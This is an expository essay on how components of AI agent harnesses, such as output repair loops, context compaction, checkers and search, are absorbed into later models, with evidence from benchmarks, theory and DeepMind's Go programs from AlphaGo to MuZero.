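# Absorption of Human-Built Harness Components into Later AI Models

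## What a harness is and how a part of it can disappear

Most AI systems today combine a trained model with software that people wrote around it. The software gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls, stores its notes, checks its answers and determines when to stop. Engineers call this software a harness, or a scaffold. Several well-known AI results came from models working inside elaborate harnesses, and later models reached some of the same results with far less help. Absorption means that a model now does the work of a part that people once designed by hand.

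People disagree about how regularly absorption happens. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers train a model inside a harness, the model takes over some of the harness's functions, and engineers delete the code that performed them. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared the effects of different harnesses on standard tests of AI agents, think harnesses will probably remain at least as important as they are now. The question matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress, because they have to decide how much a result counts when human engineering produced part of it.

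### Model, harness and component

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model without further software has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to use a tool, but another program has to carry it out. Hugging Face reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, but notes that "harness" is also used more broadly for everything except the model. The broader usage suits the question of absorption because either layer can become unnecessary when the model improves.

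Suppose a shop wants to turn customers' emails into database records. The database accepts only JSON, a text format with strict rules about braces, quotation marks and commas. Each record must also follow a schema, a list of required fields and their types. The shop's program prompts the model for only JSON, but an older model often adds a friendly sentence before the first brace or drops a comma. So the program strips the stray text, fixes the punctuation and checks the result against the schema. If the record still fails, the program sends the faulty output back to the model with the error message. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of output formats, used such a loop with up to three repair attempts.

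Each separable part of such a program is a component: the insistent instruction, the mending routine, the comparison with the schema, the retry loop. The comparison is also a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, although this one checks only the answer's form. Larger harnesses have larger components. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness of a modern coding agent into twelve modules and treats five as core: tools, context and memory, planning, subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) and skills (written procedures that the agent loads when needed). Gundlach and colleagues also count methods that sample many answers and choose among them, such as majority voting.

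Harnesses have memory components because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task overflows the window, the harness must remove some of the text. The crudest method, truncation, discards the oldest messages. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary, and the same agent continues from the shortened history. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handover note.

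A bare model stops after one answer, so nobody can measure its performance on a long task without a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. The practical substitute is a minimal harness, a plain loop with basic tools and little else. *HarnessCompass* (2026) starts from one with a single shell command as its tool, a short system prompt, and no skills or subagents. A model's native capability is what it achieves in such a setting, with no task-specific parts built by people. A harness-dependent milestone is a result first reached by a system that relied partly on hand-built components. For example, Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad systems started from problems that people had translated into a formal language, a step the 2025 system did not need.

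### Five fates of a component

When a new model arrives, a component of the old harness can meet one of five fates. Each has its own test.

| Fate | What happens | Observation that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Training on or inside the harness puts the component's function into the weights | After training, developers restore the original harness and the gain survives |
| Outgrown | A generally stronger model no longer has the weakness that the component made up for | A newer model, with no training aimed at the component's job, performs equally well with and without it |
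| Moved to the provider | The component still runs, but inside the developer's service, where users do not see it | Performance falls when someone switches the service's feature off |
| Kept | The component stays in the harness | Removing it still hurts the newest model, or it serves a purpose other than capability |
| Removed, later brought back | Developers drop the component and then restore it | Successive versions show the removal and the return, with a loss in between |

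The JSON program went through several of these at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes developers working around malformed output with open-source tools, prompting and repeated requests. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 scored below 40%. A GPT-4o model from August 2024, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%. OpenAI judged that too unreliable to build on and added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the service lowers the probability of every token the schema doesn't allow to effectively zero.

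The shop no longer needs the retry loop. The rise to 93% came from the model's weights, partly through targeted training and perhaps partly because the newer model was better in general. The published scores do not separate these two causes. The last seven points came from human-written code that had only been moved elsewhere.

By 2026 the strongest models scarcely needed constrained decoding to produce valid JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave models a source text, a question and a schema, and GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time. Only about 80% of the individual values were exactly right, so a program that checks content is still useful. Weaker models still need help producing valid JSON. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six open-weight models, none of them large, which produced it 65.0% of the time unaided and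 96.2% with constrained decoding. Whether a component is still needed therefore depends on the model and the task.

Testing for "trained in" takes more care than it may seem. If developers train a model inside an improved harness and then measure it inside that same harness, a higher score may mean only that the model has adapted to its surroundings. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoIn*, write an agent as a pair (M, H₀) of a model and its original harness, and propose the route

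(M, H₀) → (M, H*) → (M*, H₀).

Here the harness is first improved to H*. The model then learns from transcripts produced under H* and is finally tested with the original harness, H₀. This precaution has a practical basis, because a model that Dou and colleagues trained on unedited transcripts went on to cite instructions and tools that existed only in the improved harness. Learning from transcripts this way is close to distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the output of a stronger or more heavily assisted system.

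Context resets are a clear example of a component that developers could drop. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit in the same harness, so the resets became "dead weight". "Outgrown" seems the right label, but engineers would have seen the same change if training had targeted the habit. Without details of a model's training, outsiders can often tell that a component was absorbed, but not which of the two forms of absorption occurred.

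When a component such as compaction moves to the provider, its effect can be detected by testing the same model with and without the provider's service. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports such a comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI used its own service to retain the reasoning and compact the history, the same model scored 38.3%. The weights had not changed, so the difference measures what the service contributed. Sometimes a component can be divided between the service and the weights. McAteer quotes OpenAI's description of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,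 as "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. In that case, the service still does the summarising, but the skill of working with compaction is in the weights.

Some harness components survive because they still improve results, and others because they restrict the model. In Anthropic's account of a harness for building complete applications, an engineer kept the planner, an agent that expands a short request into a full specification, because without it Claude Opus 4.6 built applications with fewer features. The second kind of component was never meant to make up for a weakness in the model. McAteer argues that a model that absorbed its own permissions would have eliminated them. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers store access credentials where code written by the model cannot reach them. They prefer this to any safeguard that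 relies on the model being unable to misuse a credential. Components that restrict the model become more necessary as it becomes more capable, so their survival is not evidence against absorption.

The same application-building project includes a small example of components being removed and then restored. The engineer first cut the harness back radically, could not match the original's performance, and switched to removing one component at a time. This all happened within a single project. It would be stronger evidence that the removal was premature if a developer had committed to releasing a version without a component and then restored it in a later release.

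Only "trained in" and "outgrown" count as absorption, because they are the only cases in which the model itself does the work. A skill in the weights is available wherever the model is used, including in tasks and harnesses that its developers never considered. Constrained decoding, even when hidden from users, only enforces the format of the output. The distinction matters less for predicting what customers will be able to buy. The essay *Language Models will be Scaffolds* predicts that the "language models" people use in the near future will be what researchers now call scaffolds. If that is right, users will stop seeing many components that no model has absorbed, and a forecast about products could come true even if a forecast about native capability failed.

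### Wrappers and human knowledge in training

People can also put their knowledge into a system before the model is finished. They may choose which features of a game board it receives as input, give it records of expert play to imitate, or design practice problems around a particular test. AISafety.info excludes changes to the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), from its definition of scaffolding. This exclusion is useful because an engineer can quickly delete a wrapper and rerun the same model, but has to train another model to find out whether human knowledge in training was necessary.

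The best-known examples of human input disappearing from AI systems, especially the game-playing programs from AlphaGo to MuZero, mainly concern knowledge built into training. The current argument about coding agents is mainly about wrappers, and a pattern in one need not hold in the other. A developer who removes expert game records usually replaces them with a lot of computation, while a developer who removes a wrapper may have only a better model to replace it with.

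In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The shop's schema check could serve as the scoring rule, giving 1 for a valid record and 0 for an invalid one. The check would then move from the shop's harness into the developer's training process.

Tree search looks ahead before choosing a move. The program lists the moves available from the current position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. Ten options per turn give a thousand sequences after three turns, so practical versions estimate how promising each branch is and mostly search the best ones. Search can run as part of a harness while the system is in use. It can also run during training, where the model learns to imitate the moves it selects. Later systems in a lineage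 may drop one of these uses and keep the other.

### The forecasting question

A result that needed hand-built help may be weak evidence about the model, or it may be an early sign of what the next model will do alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle-game benchmark, offers evidence for both readings. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses measure progress poorly because their benefits do not carry over to unseen games, and it excluded them from its official ranking.

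Yet the same document predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up inside models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering. Outside researchers first applied it to finished models, and OpenAI later sold a model, o1, that reasoned this way by itself. *HarnessX* (2026) gives the optimistic reading some support. It remarks that once a harness gives a small model the right tools and information, no further edit to the harness can supply reasoning that the model lacks. If so, a model that succeeds inside a harness already had much of the ability it needed. The argument is weaker when the harness contains the solution strategy itself, or searches through so many candidates that even a poor model eventually finds a good one.

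When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in early 2026, the best official score was 0.50%. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with a minimal harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.6's 97.1% was an artefact of human engineering, but anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have been poorly prepared for these later scores. The scores do not show that GPT-6 Astra absorbed the Duke strategies, but a result achieved with a harness can be an early sign of what a later model will do without that harness, even if the model gets there by another route.

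The absorption lag is the time between a model first reaching a milestone with a harness component and a later model reaching it without that component. The discount is how much less weight a forecaster gives a milestone because a harness helped to reach it. A reliably short lag would justify a small discount in a forecast several years ahead, even where a large one is correct for judging today's model. If some kinds of component are never absorbed, milestones that depend on them deserve a large discount at any forecast horizon.

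## Theoretical reasons to expect hand-built parts to lose their value

The best-known argument for absorption comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods built on people's knowledge of a subject. Engineers and researchers who expect models to make their harnesses unnecessary often cite the essay, although it predates today's language-model harnesses and doesn't mention harnesses of any kind.

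### Sutton's argument from cheaper computation

Sutton's argument starts from the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most research projects are too short for this to matter, so researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know. Sutton accepts that this always helps at first. But the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge complicates the system and makes additional computation harder to use. General methods improve as computation grows, so they eventually do better. Sutton thinks this takes only slightly longer than a typical research project.

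The support for these premises is historical. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Research on Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed features.

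Sutton names two general methods, search and learning. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect search to disappear, and search is the method that succeeds in his chess example. Harness components differ in how much human knowledge they contain. A written procedure that has a coding agent reproduce the bug, find the faulty file and then write a test contains a person's idea of how to do the job. Sutton's reasoning suggests that a better model will do as well without it. A loop that samples a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score contains almost no knowledge of the subject, and it improves with more computation. Such a loop may still move into training, as when AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search.

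*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) extends the argument to harnesses with the hypothesis that a sufficiently capable model could construct useful procedures for itself, which would leave developers' task-specific ones with little advantage. Martin (2025) quotes a similar working rule from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who says developers should add the structure that current computation and data require, then remove it later because it will hold back further improvement. Under this rule, a hand-built component makes sense as a temporary measure, and a milestone that depends on one is a normal step toward achieving the same result without it.

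Extending Sutton's argument to wrappers involves one weak step. His examples concern rival ways of building a whole system, and researchers lost years by committing to approaches based on human knowledge. A wrapper is less likely to obstruct progress. It could become unnecessary without ever having been harmful, and developers might then leave it in place for a long time.

### Objections to Sutton

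The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people design convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition networks of the time, to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this from examples would make training many times more expensive. People also choose and label the training examples. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work, and that a fair comparison would count the total cost of each approach. Sutton's essay already mentions convolution as one of the few things still built into modern vision networks, so the disagreement is about how much this matters.

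Brooks's objection is relevant to the absorption lag. Engineers have to write practice tasks and scoring rules to train a component's function into a model, so the lag depends on whether a developer thinks the component is worth that effort. A component that only a few customers need could stay hand-built for years, even if a model could easily learn its function.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that Sutton's evidence comes from a narrow range of problems. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes games, object classification and speech recognition as closed-ended, whereas common sense is open-ended. Language models have since weakened this objection, because they do well on many kinds of open-ended tasks. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton named the success of neural networks at language as one of the field's surprises and said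 that general methods "have just totally won". But he also said that language models are a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make today's language models themselves partly a human-built shortcut.

An earlier paper by Marcus, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), counts Monte Carlo tree search, the form of look-ahead used in DeepMind's Go programs, as knowledge that the designers put in. Sutton counts search as a general method. Their disagreement makes the prediction hard to test, because a defender of Sutton can call any component that survives "general" and any that disappears "human knowledge". A fair test would have to classify the components before the result is known.

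*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's conclusion but distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. As computation grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. By analogy, a component that tells a model how to do a job may become useless sooner than one that connects it to the right database. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) disputes a cruder idea than Sutton's, the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", and attributes its spread partly to misreadings of his essay. Under Sutton's argument, people still have to invent methods that can use the extra computation.

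In Sutton's account, hand-built structure loses out because the supply of human labour grows much more slowly than computation. Patel objected that if AI systems can do the researchers' work, the supply of labour will grow with computation, and elaborate custom solutions might become worthwhile again. Sutton doubted that expertise from other agents would beat learning from experience, but he also called the bitter lesson an observation about one seventy-year period that need not hold for the next seventy. Patel's objection also applies to harnesses, since models can now write and revise them.

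### Brown's prediction about reasoning models

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the reasoning model o1, argued against harnesses in a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Brown called harnesses a crutch and said, "The ideal harness is no harness." As the main evidence, Brown cited the complicated programs that developers wrote before o1, which called models such as GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of them. Reasoning models then did the same work in response to a single question, and in many ways the old scaffolding made their results worse.

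Brown expected more capable models to replace the scaffolds that people were building around reasoning models too. Brown also expected this of routers, which send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model, because OpenAI was aiming for a single model that would handle both. Brown was less sure about routers ("I could be wrong about this") and agreed that such components were useful at the time. Brown advised developers not to spend six months on something they might have to throw away six months later.

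The precedent is a favourable case for absorption because the old programs got a model to work in steps, which a model can do within its own text. Brown also stressed that the base model had to be good enough first, and thought that training GPT-2 to reason would have achieved almost nothing. A component may therefore remain necessary for a long time and then become unnecessary fairly suddenly, once the base model passes a threshold. The time one component takes to be absorbed is a poor guide to the time another will take if it needs a different level of ability.

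Brown accepted some components outside the weights, such as a tool that checks whether a chess move is legal, provided that the model decides when to use it. But Brown objected to a harness that lets the model take back an illegal move, because a robot that has broken something cannot undo the action.

A year later, in July 2026, a Latent Space newsletter described harness engineering as increasingly the centre of agent design. According to a Latent Space article, Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer (the network design behind large language models), found it hard to say what had caused the previous winter's jump in capability. He mentioned changes to the harness, changes to the later stages of training and new base models. These reports are weak evidence against Brown's prediction because he set no date. Developers could also have discarded every scaffold they had in 2025 and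 still be building new ones for harder work.

### What a harness can compute and a single call cannot

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied when a model can learn to do alone what it does inside a harness. Their theorem concerns whether a driver can get from junction s to junction t on a map of N junctions joined by one-way streets. Inside the harness, the model only answers whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The harness runs a breadth-first search. It keeps a list of junctions reached, starting with s, and queries the model to find where the streets from each one lead. It adds new junctions to the list until it reaches t or has none left to check. This takes at most N² questions, or 10,000 for a map of 100 junctions, and memory proportional to N.

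Without the harness, the model must read the whole map and answer, using at most a short chain of thought. Gai and colleagues prove in three steps that no model of a certain type can do this correctly for every map.

1. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can imitate it, using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.
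2. A short chain of thought does not take the model outside this class. The theorem allows about c·log₂(n+1) tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is any constant. With k possible symbols, there are roughly (n+1) to the power c·log₂k different chains of that length. This number grows only polynomially, so a circuit of acceptable size can check all the chains in parallel, at the cost of two more layers.
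3. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in a class called NL, which contains the problems that a machine with very little memory could solve if it always guessed correctly. A TC⁰ circuit for route-finding would give TC⁰ circuits for everything in NL. Most theorists believe that this is impossible.

The theorem depends on the last belief, written NL ⊄ TC⁰, which has not been proved. It also assumes that the model has a fixed depth, a size that grows at most polynomially with the input, and limited numerical precision, and that a single simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths. To count as solving the problem, the model must be right on every map, however large. The result therefore does not show that a particular model will fail on a map of 100 junctions, or on most maps of any size. Where the result applies, better training cannot help, because no setting of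 the weights would solve the problem.

The theorem shows only that a gap exists. The evidence that the gap can close comes mainly from experiments in the same paper, in which Gai and colleagues trained "student" models on transcripts of a model of the same size or smaller working in a harness. On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, students the same size as the original model (about 0.68 million parameters) did worse than the harnessed version however the researchers varied the training data. Sufficiently large students matched and then surpassed it. A same-size student could match a simpler harness, which deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error, but only on problems like those the original model had trained on. In an arithmetic task with twenty steps, models that had learned to write out at least nineteen of them did as well without the search harness as with it. Models trained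 on much shorter chains did far worse without the harness.

The pattern also appeared with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The harness used 85 calls to collect separate attempts and then merge them in stages, and it scored 43.6%. A student of the same size that had to produce everything in one go levelled off near 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap. Wang and Huang (2026) take the theory to predict that a harness will help less as models grow, provided the larger model can represent the task directly (*Harness Leverage Across Model Size*).

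These results fit Brown's precedent well. For an input of a million tokens, log₂(n+1) is only about 20, and reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens before answering. The constant c makes the comparison rough, but chains that grow faster than the logarithm of the input fall outside the theorem. However, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that a model trained to answer without a chain of thought has the same limits as any other model that answers in one pass. Developers can shorten a chain only until every remaining step depends on earlier ones. Absorption of this kind can save engineering work, but the user still pays for much of the computation.

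### A checker on short and long tasks

A model that can handle a small map may fail on a larger one, and models also become less reliable on longer tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a "snowball error", in which one early mistake ruins all later reasoning. A simple calculation shows what this implies for a checker, a component that finds and fixes some mistakes.

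Suppose a task has n steps, each step independently goes wrong with probability e, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A checker that repairs half of all mistakes raises this to (1 − e/2)ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Steps | Success without checker | Success with checker | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 60% | 24 |
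| 99.5% | 20 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99.5% | 200 | 37% | 61% | 24 |

When the model improves from 95% to 99.5% per step, the checker loses most of its value on the twenty-step task. It regains all of that value when people give the better model a task ten times as long. This is because the gain depends almost entirely on n × e, the expected number of mistakes in the whole task, which is 1 in the first and third rows and 0.1 in the second. For small e, the checker raises a success rate of s to roughly √s. The gain is largest, at 25 percentage points, when the model alone would succeed a quarter of the time. It is small when the model hardly ever fails or almost always fails. At 95% per step over 200 steps, for example, the checker raises success from almost zero to 0.6%.

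Someone who reruns an old benchmark as models improve will therefore see the checker become unnecessary, while someone who builds products will keep using it because customers hand over longer tasks. The benchmark is the relevant case for the absorption lag, because a milestone is also a fixed task.

The calculation assumes that the checker keeps catching half the mistakes. A stronger model might make subtler ones, and an old checker would then lose value faster than the table shows. If the model learns to check its own steps, e falls and the external checker has fewer mistakes left to repair. Mistakes in real work also tend to cluster, and many tasks allow later recovery. These complications change the percentages, but a longer task will still usually give a checker more mistakes to catch.

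### Functions that weights cannot hold

These arguments all concern work that a model could do by computing more or knowing more. Some parts of a harness do other kinds of work, and theory gives no reason to expect the model's weights to absorb them.

**Fresh information.** Training fixes what the weights contain. Brown gives the example of a person's date of birth. Without web access, a model either knows it or doesn't, and thinking longer produces only an educated guess. The same applies to this morning's prices, the contents of a private database, and what a particular user wants. In *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*, Khattab (2025) advises developers to separate what an application must accomplish from the machinery that accomplishes it. The next model may make the machinery obsolete, but somebody still has to state the aim. A model can learn when to search and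 what to ask, so it can absorb the skill of finding information, but it still needs a connection to the source.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) describes older harnesses that ran code, inspected data and handled errors on the model's behalf, with separate routines for drafting, debugging and improving. Newer models have learned to use tools, so they can decide what to run and when. Engineers can then delete the routines, but they still need the program that carries out the model's requests.

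As McAteer argues, a model that absorbed its own permissions would have eliminated them. Training can make forbidden actions rarer, but the limits also have to hold when the model is mistaken or an attacker has manipulated it. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) counts sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) as part of a harness and recommends a permanent fix whenever an agent makes a mistake. A better model may no longer need many of those fixes, but a sandbox protects against mistakes that nobody has seen yet.

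A model can learn to check its own work, and this may improve the work, but it doesn't give anyone else an independent reason to trust the result, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the work and the check. Wang and Huang ran small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, on tasks that required them to produce files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, with nothing in the exit status to show that the work was missing. A separate program found the failures by looking in the folder. Larger models will presumably fail this way less often, but measuring how often still requires a separate check. In the same study, switching off the checks inside one harness produced no reliable change in scores at any model size. Checks can therefore be necessary for measuring a model's results even when they do little to improve them.

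## What was removed and what stayed from AlphaGo to MuZero

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The rules settle who controls more of the board at the end, so checking the result separately takes no extra work. Between 2016 and 2020, DeepMind published four programs that learned Go: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each program after the first worked without something that people had supplied to the one before. Tree search, the largest hand-designed part, stayed in all four. Where the table gives two years, the first is for the preprint and the second is for the journal article.

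| Component | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017, 2018) | MuZero (2019, 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | About 30 million positions | None | None | None |
| Hand-written features | Yes, including tactical ones | None | None in Go; counters for special rules in chess and shogi | None in Go; a longer move history in chess |
| Rollout policy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Policy and value networks | Separate | Combined | Combined | Combined, plus a learned model of the game |
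| Board symmetries | Used | Used | Not used | Not used |
| Rules used in search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to list the legal moves in the current position |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The parts of AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, the first of these programs, chose its moves. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, which the search used to decide which moves to explore. A value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search did not have to follow every line to the end of the game.

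AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions on an online Go server, and it was right 57% of the time. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the copy's games supplied the training data for the value network. The search still worked better with the network that only imitated people than with the stronger self-trained copy, presumably because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

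Two other parts contained more direct human knowledge. The rollout policy was a small program that played a game out from a position in the search. It recognised patterns of stones that people had specified, and it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network. AlphaGo calculated the position's value by averaging the rollout's result with the value network's estimate.

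The other part was the description of the board, which the policy network received as 48 grids of numbers for each position. Some recorded where the stones were and how recently each was played. Others recorded what a player would normally have to work out, such as how many stones a move would capture or whether a ladder would succeed. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a fleeing group of stones.

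In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 graphics processors (GPUs). Training on 50 GPUs had taken about three weeks for the human games, a day for self-play and a week for the value network. A larger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

Silver and colleagues also measured how much the parts contributed, using Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. On a single machine, the complete program rated 2,890, compared with 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without the rollouts. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. The hand-written features also helped. When the policy network received only the stones and the timing of recent moves, AlphaGo won 34% of its games against the version with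 all 48 grids.

Removing the rollouts lowered AlphaGo's rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network did. An engineer reading these figures in 2016 would have kept the rollouts, yet the next published version had none and was far stronger. Removing one component shows how much it contributes alongside the other parts of that version, but is a poor guide to whether a later version will need it, because the later version may have a much better network doing a related job.

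### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., Nature, October 2017) removed the human games, the tactical features and the rollouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one. The new program learned in a loop by imitating its own search.

1. The network starts with random weights. Given a position s, it outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player about to move.
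2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. In each one it goes down the tree of positions examined so far, choosing at every step the move a with the highest value of

   Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after that move, P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave it, and N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum is the total number of tries across all moves b available in the position. The constant k sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.
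3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses that value to update the averages for every move on the path. If the game is over there, the rules supply the true result.
4. After the last simulation, the program converts the number of tries for each move into a new list of probabilities, π, and picks its move from that list.
5. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z for each position, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
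6. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%.

The search produces better moves than the network alone because it examines the positions that follow each move. The network may give a move a high probability at first but rate the position a few moves later as bad. The search then tries that move less often, and training teaches the network to give it a lower probability from the start. The rules determine the real results of finished games and of simulated lines that reach the end of a game. Without those results, the network would learn only from its own estimates.

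Training minimises a single quantity, the loss l:

(p, v) = f_θ(s),  l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and s is the position together with its recent history. The first term is the squared difference between the actual result z and the predicted result v. In the second term, πᵀ log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. The minus sign makes the term smallest when p equals π. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term penalises large weights, which reduces the risk that the network memorises its training games.

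Suppose the network gives the three legal moves in a position probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search runs 320 simulations on the first, 1,200 on the second and 80 on the third, so π is 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is then about 1.12. It would be about 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the network also predicted a result of 0.1 and the player won, the first term adds (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. Training would therefore raise the probability of the second move and the predicted result for the position.

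This is distillation in which the assisted system and the student share one network. Ordinary distillation ends when the student has learned what the teacher can do, but here improving the student also strengthens the search, which gives the student more to learn.

### What AlphaGo Zero gained and what it still used

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it played the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same match conditions, and won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs (Google's processors for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. A second run, with twice as many blocks of layers in the network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Both runs used 64 GPUs to train the network, not counting the hardware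 that played the games.

Silver and colleagues rated the resulting program in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Human games, features and rollouts | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
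| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human knowledge, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older type of network. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but began its training on human games and kept the hand-written features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11, so removing the three parts together did not weaken the program in the end. The match doesn't show whether any one of them made Master weaker.

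In another experiment, Silver and colleagues tested the effect of human games by training a network of the same design to predict the moves in them. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54% accuracy against 49% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Learning from human games produced good play quickly, but the program became stronger without them, which is close to the pattern in Sutton's essay.

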